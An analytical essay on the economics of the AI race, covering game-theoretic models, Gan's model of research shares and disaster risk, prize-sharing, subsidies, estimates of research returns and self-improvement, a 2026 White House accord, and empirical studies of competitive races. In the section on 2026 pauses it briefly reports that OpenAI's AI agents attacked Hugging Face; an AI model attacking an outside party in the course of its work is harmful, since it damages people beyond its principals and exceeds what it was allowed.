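People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows payoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's example if each firm decides once whether to stop now or race forever. Each entry is a firm's expected payoff in multiples of its current income, and only the hazard rate differs between the columns.

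| | Hazard rate of 0.45 | Hazard rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 |
| Race while the rival stops | 20 | 1.7 |
| Both race | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Stop while the rival races | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 20 instead of 10 by racing against a rival that has stopped, and 3.3 instead of 1.3 by racing against one that hasn't. In the second column, a firm wants to stop if it expects its rival to stop, and to race if it expects its rival to race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

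In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs something that changes the payoffs, such as penalties or a threat to retaliate. In a stag hunt, an agreement can hold without penalties if each side believes the other will keep it, so good inspection may be enough.

The argument that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the labs believing that the danger is high. That argument also fits firms above the critical size in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, at least in the simplified example. With a 60% chance of disaster, a firm races if its rival does, but it would lose 20 by racing alone. If the chance were 40%, it would gain 20 by racing alone, and the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

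Firms in a prisoner's dilemma can still show restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the frontier is ahead of safety. At low levels of risk, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety. At high levels, keeping pace is the only possible outcome, at least among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Faster progress in safety also favours restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm that conceals its latest model can build a lead before its rival responds.

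The opposing case is that the labs, or the governments behind them, don't think the danger is high enough to deter them from racing. RAND's model of the international race, which weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Labs may also disagree about the danger. If one lab believes it is in the first column and another believes it is in the second, the first will race, and the second will too once it realises this. This resembles Polborn's result that the most reckless competitor sets the pace.

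### What the laboratories said and did in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei said that he would prefer a general pause, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

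We can't tell from these statements which game the labs are playing. In both columns of the table, a firm would rather both firms stop than both race, so it would truthfully support a general pause in either case. The columns differ in whether a firm would stay stopped after its rival had stopped. A lab can't show in an interview that it would, and it may not know itself.

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence than the labs' statements, because the labs lost time by pausing. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training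 of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September.

The pauses show that a lab will sometimes slow down without a binding agreement. But they were partial and temporary, and they followed security failures in the labs' own systems. Such failures could expose a lab to lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers, so it has a private reason to fix them. A pause of this kind therefore doesn't show how the lab weighs a disaster that would also hurt its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their August pauses within two weeks of each other, but both had recently had security incidents, so the timing doesn't show that one slowed down because the other had.

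A better test would be a pause that a lab announced in advance and rivals could verify. An analyst could then see whether the rivals slowed down or used the time to get ahead.

### Sharing the prize

Since enmity raises the risk, one remedy is to make losing less bad. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to include such a promise and finds that, in a wide range of cases, firms would benefit from joining.

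The table of disaster risks above shows roughly how much sharing the prize could reduce the risk. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and can see each other's capabilities. If the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, losing is worth half as much as winning. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23%.

Sharing the prize has a similar effect in the stopping game. If $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster at the upper bound falls from 78% to 58%. Even complete sharing leaves a 22% chance, because each firm's own prize still grows as it advances.

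A promise to share is worth little if the winner becomes too powerful for anyone to enforce it. Money may also be poor compensation for what a loser fears, especially if the competitors are states that care about military power.

### Compute prices and safety subsidies

Higher compute prices slow all the labs, but they also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied this trade-off in a 2023 paper that Gan cites. They found that when competitors are alike, higher compute prices promote safety only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does.

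Suppose a price rise halves the compute a lab can buy, and the lab keeps the same split between performance and safety. If performance is proportional to compute and safety to its square root, performance falls by 50% and safety by only 29%, so the lab has 41% more safety for each unit of performance. If safety is instead proportional to compute and performance to its square root, the lab has 29% less safety for each unit of performance. An analyst would need to know how safety research scales, which is probably much harder to measure than how performance scales.

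Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make the race safer by letting firms pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private labs to be more careful.

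A subsidy for safety work can also lead labs to put more resources into speed. In the earlier example, two labs each have 60 units of compute and use 20 for speed and 40 for safety. If a government gives each lab 15 more units that it may use only for safety, each moves 5 of its own units from safety to speed, so its safety compute rises by 10 instead of 15. The subsidy still cuts the chance of disaster from 33% to 17%, but it also makes the race faster.

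### One lab's commitment to slow down

A lab might also commit to moving more slowly. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

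In the two-lab example without the subsidy, if one lab commits to 17 units of speed instead of 20, its rival cuts back to about 19. The first lab's chance of winning safely rises slightly, from 33.3% to 33.7%. If it commits to 10 units, its rival cuts back only to 16.5, and the first lab's chance falls to 31.5%. A lab that cares only about winning safely would therefore commit to a small cut on its own, but not a large one.

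## Estimating how much faster an AI race runs

How much a lab's research slows when the lab puts less into it, or speeds up with a bigger budget, depends mainly on the elasticity of research speed to research input. This is the percentage by which research speeds up when input rises by 1%. If the elasticity is $\varepsilon$, quadrupling the budget multiplies speed by $4^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the effect on a race that would otherwise take 18 months.

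| Elasticity | Speed with four times the budget | Race length if budgets are otherwise constant | Race length if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 11.9 months | 13.0 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 9.0 months | 11.2 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 5.9 months | 9.5 months |

The last column uses the formula for the arrival date in Gan's model, given below. A bigger budget saves less time in this model because the lab's compute would have grown anyway. If compute doubles every six months, a lab given four times as much has today what it would otherwise have in a year, so it can't reach any milestone more than a year early, whatever the elasticity.

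The same reasoning applies to a lab that starts late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

### What the published estimates measure

Most estimates for AI give a related number, the return to research. This is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, where efficiency means getting the same performance from less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of diminishing returns that affect it. If $R$ is research input and $A$ is the level of technology, progress per unit of time is proportional to

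$$R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

A $\lambda$ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If $A$ measures efficiency, the return to research is $\lambda/\beta$.

The elasticity in the first table is $\lambda$ alone, because four times the input multiplies speed by $4^{\lambda}$ at every level of technology. Historical growth rates are enough to estimate only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is the return to research. The return is 1 whether $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3 or both 0.8, but a fourfold budget multiplies speed by 1.5 in the first case and by 3.0 in the second. So knowing that the return to AI research is about 1 isn't enough to work out how much faster a richer lab would go.

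Tadepalli's comparison of estimates includes these:

| Field | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the compute needed to run them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the return at about 1. They take one estimate that training efficiency triples each year, assume that research effort also triples, and divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. Other estimates they list for yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5 times to 10 times, which would put the return between 0.4 and 2.1 if effort still tripled.

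Much of this uncertainty comes from missing data. Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much compute has gone into training models since 2024, and almost no information on how labs divide their research spending.

### Researchers, chips and waiting time

A lab spends its research budget on both people and compute, and may not be able to increase both. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, buying 1% more of an input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries.

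Suppose this share also holds for research as a whole and stays constant. Doubling staff alone then raises research effort by 26% and, at an elasticity of 0.5, raises speed by 12%. Doubling compute alone raises speed by 26%, and doubling both raises it by 41%. A lab that hires away a rival's researchers but can't get more chips would gain fairly little speed.

An AI race might speed up very little if labs can't easily replace research compute with labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily they can. Their baseline model implies that the two are strong substitutes. But if researchers need ever larger experiments to learn what works in the largest models, the same data imply that labour and compute are strong complements, so adding one helps little without adding the other. Whitfill and Wu's later paper with Cunningham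 calls these findings inconclusive.

Some work also has to happen in sequence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. Suppose an 18-month race needs four consecutive three-month runs that money can't shorten. With an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold budget cuts the other six months to three, so the race takes 15 months instead of the 9 it would take if all the work sped up. The elasticity for the whole race is then only about 0.13.

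Direct measurements of what progress costs are rare. One comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the research organisation METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. The estimate is an average, and METR stresses that it is very uncertain. To calculate an elasticity, we would also need to know how much the cost per 1% rises when twice as many people work at once.

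### When AI speeds up AI research

Diminishing returns would matter less if each improvement in AI also made the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop with three links, and multiply their strengths:

- Research effort raises efficiency. This is the return to research, about 1.
- Efficiency raises capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
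- Capability raises research effort, because AI does more of the work. This is the link with the least evidence.

If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay constant. With these values, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The best available comparison gives a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below 15%. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

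A loop that can't sustain itself still amplifies what the labs put in. At 9% per point, the product of the three links is just under 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency then leads to a little over half of another doubling through better AI researchers, which leads to a smaller gain, and so on. If the links stayed equally strong, doubling research budgets would eventually raise efficiency by about 2.3 doublings, compared with one without the loop.

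A newer paper by Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress in the loop. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and each unit of compute has to do more work on the tasks AI can already do. If only the range of tasks grows, a lab has to spread the same compute over more of them, while if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough to sustain the acceleration, and efficiency is usually the slower one. In simulations covering the published range of inputs, 49% of draws produce a self-sustaining acceleration. That share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

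Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more willing to expect an explosion. They calculate that if AI fully automated AI research, returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The last condition is the contentious one. Their central estimates are those for vision and language models in the table above, plus one for a third field, so they aren't independent evidence.

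Early gains may also be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach. Research speeds up while low apples remain and may then return to its old pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers both the strength of the self-improvement loop and the delay before a better model makes research faster. This delay limits how quickly any acceleration appears.

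### Gan's formula for the arrival date

Gan's tenfold rise in research productivity over the race amounts to a fairly strong loop. With an elasticity of 0.5 and compute doubling every six months, Gan's numbers imply that a lab giving research a constant share $x$ of its compute finishes after

$$T(x)=12\,\log_2\!\left(1+1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

With a share of 50%, the race takes 18 months. Once we fix the length of a full-speed race, the formula no longer depends on how AI speeds up research. The strength of that feedback loop therefore affects how long a full-speed race takes, but not how the length changes with the budget.

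The 22.1 months given earlier for a lab that halves its research share would be 20.9 months with an elasticity of 0.3 and 23.1 with 0.8, so it doesn't depend much on the elasticity. The lab can't lose more than six months, because after six months it has twice as many chips.

If only one of three labs halves its share and the other two don't react, the technology still arrives after 18 months. That lab's chance of winning falls from 33% to about 27%.

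### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Slowing down is worthwhile in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Each lab devotes 5% of its compute to this research, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. But slowing down also means spending longer with models that are already dangerous.

Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole race. Let $V$ be the amount it falls if every lab takes one month longer. Gan gives each of the $n$ labs an equal share of the industry's hazard, so one lab that takes a month longer on its own reduces cumulative hazard by only $V/n$.

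The lab pays for the delay in two ways. It receives everything it owns a month later, which costs it a fraction $\rho$, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win. Gan uses the difference form of contest with arrival dates as the scores:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\kappa T_i}}{e^{-\kappa T_1}+\dots+e^{-\kappa T_n}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures decisiveness. When the labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about $\kappa(n-1)/n^2$. If the prize makes up a fraction $\pi$ of everything the labs stand to own, this costs the lab a fraction $\kappa(n-1)\pi/n$ of its own expected stake. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if $V/n$ is at least $\rho+\kappa(n-1)\pi/n$, or

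$$V\ \ge\ n\rho+\kappa(n-1)\pi.$$

With three labs, $\rho$ at 0.25% a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets one research share for all the labs, delay doesn't change who wins and the labs count the whole hazard, so the hurdle is just $\rho$, or 0.25% a month.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of the race | Chance of disaster |
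|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each lab chooses alone, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from the formula, and the other figures are Gan's. The common rule is the best one for the labs as a group, but it may not be best for everyone else. If the rule could delay the technology by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of disaster would be 47%.

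### A fourth lab and a lab that holds back

The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, which shortens the race from 27.7 months to 18 and then 14.6. The contest part of the hurdle grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, and the hazard part grows because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the danger.

But this assumes that the industry's total hazard stays the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers what happens if each new lab adds its own hazard, so that the fraction a lab counts stays fixed. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. Interpolating between Gan's results gives races of about 20, 18 and 19 months. A fourth lab would slightly delay the technology, instead of bringing it forward by more than three months as under the first assumption, although the total risk still rises. The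 second assumption seems more natural if accidents happen inside particular labs.

One lab's restraint hardly changes the date in either case, because the date depends on the fastest lab. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the formula, the rivals then finish after about 20 months. The chance of disaster falls to 57%. That drop is 27% as large as it would be if every lab were held to 0.06%.

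If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than $n(n-2)$ times what a lab keeps without winning, where $n$ is the number of labs. With three labs, Gan's values put the prize exactly at that threshold.

### Open source in the model

In Gan's model, open source slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. When every lab publishes every finding immediately, no lab can get ahead, so a lab gains nothing by moving faster, and its research adds to a danger that it shares in full.

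Labs have less to compete for when rivals can use what they discover. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the incentive to race, and foreign labs can read what they publish too. The result also depends on Gan's model averaging the labs' research, which means that three labs that publish everything advance no faster than one lab with the same research share. If their findings added up instead, the same effort would move the shared frontier faster.

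### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

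Gan concludes that auditing won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speed as before. It could even shorten the race. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, progress would be less dangerous, and the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. By the formula, the race would then take about 16 months instead of 18. The chance of disaster would still fall from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be 4%.

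This probably overstates the response. A lab that gives 75% of its compute to research and 25% to safety has none left for customers, which it can afford in the model only because Gan leaves out customer revenue. The model also leaves out some effects of audits. For example, a lab could stop a training run if an auditor found a serious problem, which would slow the race without any rule about speed.

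### How far to trust the numbers

The 18-month figure is an assumption. Gan takes it and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that a lab at full speed gives half its compute to research. Gan then sets $\kappa$ so that three racing labs would choose that share. We can therefore use the model to estimate how the race would change under other rules, but not as evidence that competition produces an 18-month race.

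The fit also determines only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$. No one has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a lab, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The same three labs would take 29.4 months if the contest were half as decisive and 14.6 months if it were twice as decisive.

In the 14.6-month result, which is also the result for four labs, each lab puts 95% of its compute into research and 5% into safety, as it does in the response to the audits. A lab whose customers pay for its chips couldn't do that for long, because it would have no compute left to serve them.

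The 69-month estimate depends on how dangerous the technology is. The 75% chance of disaster at full speed and the 40% that Gan uses to fit the benefit of safety research are both judgements from the same scenario. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead, the best common research share rises to 0.72%, and the formula gives about 48 months. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose the 50% share, because discounting alone would push them above it.

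Gan's claim that the contest causes most of the extra danger depends on the order of the calculation. If the contest is removed first and labs are then made to count the whole hazard, the contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk. In the reverse order, it accounts for 39%. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight of every private gain from speed. With a 25% chance of disaster at full speed, the shares are 69% and 20%. The order matters less for the arrival date. By the formula, the contest accounts for about 73% of the 51 months between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and about 63% if it is removed second.

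The fit also fails for short races. If the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes three labs settle on a 50% share. In a 9-month race, a month's delay removes the most hazard at a research share of 16%, and less at higher shares. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the same stretch include races this short, ranging from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075 instead of fitting it again, labs in a 9-month race put everything they can into research and finish in 7 months.

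The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. Racing labs finish well before labs under a common rule in every case Gan reports. I put much less weight on the difference between three labs and four, because its sign depends on one assumption about hazard.

### Merging AI projects

Several labs could also merge into one project, which would have all their compute and staff, and they would no longer compete with each other. If three equal labs would each progress at speed 1 alone, the merged project progresses at speed $3^{\varepsilon}$.

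| Elasticity | Fastest of three separate labs | One merged project | Three separate labs, if their progress adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |

Merging is faster at every elasticity if only the best result counts, and slower if the total counts. The total is the right measure when labs share everything and their findings don't overlap, or when a single lucky breakthrough ends the race and each lab's luck is independent, as in the earlier example of splitting a budget. Separate labs do better than a merged project once each can use a large enough share of what the others find. That share is about 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, 37% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.8.

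How much faster a race runs depends partly on why returns diminish. If a large lab is inefficient because its managers can't coordinate so many people, three smaller labs avoid the problem. But if there are only so many good ideas to try, three labs will try many of the same ones, and their combined progress will be less than three times that of one lab, even if they share everything.

Compute is the main reason to think a merged project would be faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Rival labs presumably repeat many of each other's experiments, and a merged project could run each one only once. It could also train a larger model than any of its members could alone. By Gan's formula, a project that had three labs' compute and still gave half of it to research would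 finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18.

The argument that the merged project would be slower rests mostly on motive. It has three times the compute, so it falls behind the separate labs only if it cuts its research share by more than two thirds, from 50% to below about 17%. In Gan's model it would cut far more, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger itself. If it served only its owners' interests, it would take the same 69 months as labs under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources shifts them toward speed, which supports the same argument.

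A single project may also back too few approaches. It could fund several independent teams, but its managers would have to keep paying for ideas they thought were probably wrong. Rival labs fund a range of approaches without anyone having to plan it. Investors may put more money into a single project because it expects no competition on price, or they may feel less urgency because no rival is about to overtake it.

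A merger within one country would probably leave a foreign rival. If that rival were equally strong, Gan's result for two labs would apply, and the race would take 27.7 months, still longer than with three separate labs. But a government might create the merged project in order to win, and could then insist on a high research share whatever the danger. With the same pooled compute, the race could take anywhere from about one year to nearly six, depending on what the people in charge wanted.

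## Checking the model against experiments and real races

The estimates for AI depend on how labs respond to one another, and researchers can't test this by rerunning the AI race with a fourth lab. They can check whether competitors in other races behave as the models predict. The most informative studies compare races that differ in one respect, such as the number of rivals.

A comparison with experiments or real races tests a model only if some result would count against it. A new rival makes each lab spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. An analyst who chooses between the models after seeing the data can explain either a rise or a fall in spending. The analyst therefore has to choose the model beforehand, based on what the competitors pay for and what they can observe.

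### Adding rivals to a programming contest

In a Tullock contest, each additional rival after the first reduces every competitor's effort. This prediction would be wrong if people in contests with more competitors did as well as equally able people in contests with fewer. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested it with contests held on the programming site TopCoder between 2001 and 2007.

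Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs that solved three problems, and earlier correct solutions earned more points. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Every room got the same problems, so each problem in effect served as several contests with slightly different numbers of rivals. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one problem in one room.

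The number of people in a room varied largely by accident, because entrants don't arrive in multiples of 20 and some who register never turn up. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings. Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6% of the mean score of 283.

In a Tullock contest, going from 18 to 19 competitors cuts each one's effort by 5%, and its progress by 2.5% if progress grows with the square root of effort. The measured drop is about two thirds as large. This comparison is loose because a point in the contest isn't a unit of progress.

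The study uses scores as an indirect measure of effort. Nobody could work longer than 75 minutes, so less effort means less concentration. Contestants can attack each other's programs after the coding phase, and a larger room has more attackers. This doesn't explain the lower scores in larger rooms, because scores from before the attacks fell by the same amount.

Scores also fell by 5.7 points per extra competitor in contests without a cash prize. Contestants may care about their rank for its own sake, or because employers look at it. Or people may concentrate less in a crowd, whatever the prize.

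The main limitation is that 99% of the contests had between 15 and 20 competitors. Boudreau and colleagues got a similar estimate, 5.4 points, after adding special contests with a wider range of sizes, but even these provide little evidence about a race between three or four labs. Testing the Tullock formula at that scale would require many contests with one, two, three and four entrants.

### When a larger field finds a better answer

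If results depend partly on luck, adding a competitor should lower the best result less than the average, and might raise the best result on problems where nobody knows which approach will work. If the best result fell as much as the average even on those problems, that would count against the prediction.

On TopCoder, each extra competitor lowered the score of a contestant at the 90th percentile by 9.4 points, but the best score in the room by only 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The added chance that someone would find an exceptional solution therefore roughly made up for the loss of effort.

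Boudreau and colleagues then separated the problems by how many fields of knowledge they drew on. About half drew on a single field and had a standard solution method. In one of these, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length. The solution used a well-known mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

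| Change in score per extra competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems from several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should let anyone enter when a problem is highly uncertain. There is good evidence that the two kinds of problem differ, but much weaker evidence that more rivals improve the best score. If the estimates for the two kinds of problem are independent, the published standard errors imply a 95% range of about −1.6 to +5.9 points for the last figure in the table. A larger field may therefore have no effect on the best solution to an uncertain problem.

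Adding competitors also increases the number of attempts only if each of them keeps trying. In a 2020 study of commercial logo contests, Gross found that some competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier entries, but heavy competition led them to stop putting effort into new work. A model that treats each rival as one independent draw leaves out both effects.

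### Racing to publish protein structures

In the models of dangerous races, competitors give up safety to gain speed. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a milder version of this choice in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams can't see each other's progress. A team that keeps working produces a better structure, but a rival may publish first.

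Structural biology is useful here because researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Quality can therefore be measured separately from importance. Hill and Stein predicted how often each of 20,434 structures would be cited, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They call this prediction the structure's potential.

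If competition leads to rushed work, proteins with high potential should attract more races, and teams should solve them sooner and less well. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

- The chance that teams raced for the same structure was about 4 percentage points higher, compared with about 6% for low-potential proteins.
- Teams deposited the structure about 0.2 years sooner after collecting their data, a reduction of 11%.
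- Its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality. The quality gap shrank by only 10%. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the time saved was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for poorer work is therefore stronger than the evidence for faster work.

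Hill and Stein also examined about 4,200 structures from structural genomics consortia, which are publicly funded groups set up to map a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of these structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. In these groups, quality fell less as a project's potential rose, as we would expect if competition for credit causes the decline. But researchers who care less about credit also have less reason to hurry even without a rival, so the smaller decline may not be due to competition. Hill and Stein's survey experiment addresses this problem more directly by randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Scientists in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when competition was greater. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but they support the same explanation.

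Most of the effect must come from the fear of a race, because actual races are too rare to explain it. If only the structures that were actually raced suffered, each would have to be about 17 standard deviations worse to produce the whole gap, which is impossible. The fear has some basis, since nearly two thirds of scientists in an older survey had been beaten to a result at least once. A model that includes only the rivals who turn out to exist would understate how much competition changes behaviour.

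Teams that finish second in this field are also rewarded fairly well. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure received 21% fewer citations. If citations measured the whole reward, the loser would get 44% of the two teams' total. In their 2023 draft, they reported that beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. People can therefore cut corners even without winner-take-all prizes.

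Whether the race brings useful knowledge sooner depends on how good the structure has to be. A drug designer who can work with a rough structure may get it two or three months earlier. One who needs a precise structure may have to wait for another team to repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein find that later work eventually recovers most of the lost quality, but repeating a typical structure costs about \$120,000. They estimate that improving rushed structures has cost \$2.3 billion to \$6.6 billion in total since 1971. In contest-model terms, competition can affect the date of the first result and the date of the first good result differently.

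The data end in 2018. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AI-predicted structures (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*), so races in this field may now be quite different.

### Disk drives and drugs

Firms race for profit rather than scientific credit, and they can spend far more than scientists. In Vickers's two-stage race, the leader does more research than the laggard. The leader does less than the laggard in a race where it already sells a product that the next invention would replace. Data on who innovates can therefore be evidence against either model, if the analyst has already decided which one fits the industry.

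Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) studied makers of computer disk drives, where a company that could store more data in the same space could take customers from its rivals. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. This agrees with Reinganum's argument about replacement and contradicts the simple version of Vickers's race. Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, limits on firms' finances, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

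A trailing firm can also improve its drives by copying the leader, while the leader has to discover something new. That would produce the same pattern without strategic behaviour. But Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when there were many entrants. Rivalry should matter less in both cases, but copying should be about as easy. This makes a strategic explanation more plausible, although it doesn't show that the frontier moved faster because laggards worked harder.

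Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, looked for racing in drug discovery and found little. They had internal data on individual research programmes at 10 major pharmaceutical firms, far more detailed than the company-wide budgets researchers usually see. If the firms were racing, each firm's investment in a programme should have depended on its rivals' investment in the same area. Once they allowed for technological opportunity, rivals' investments were only weakly correlated.

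Allowing for opportunity is essential because a scientific discovery can lead every firm to invest in treatments for a disease at the same time, even if they ignore each other. Likewise, parallel growth in AI labs' computing budgets is not evidence of a race, because the labs may all have concluded independently, from the same results, that larger models work better.

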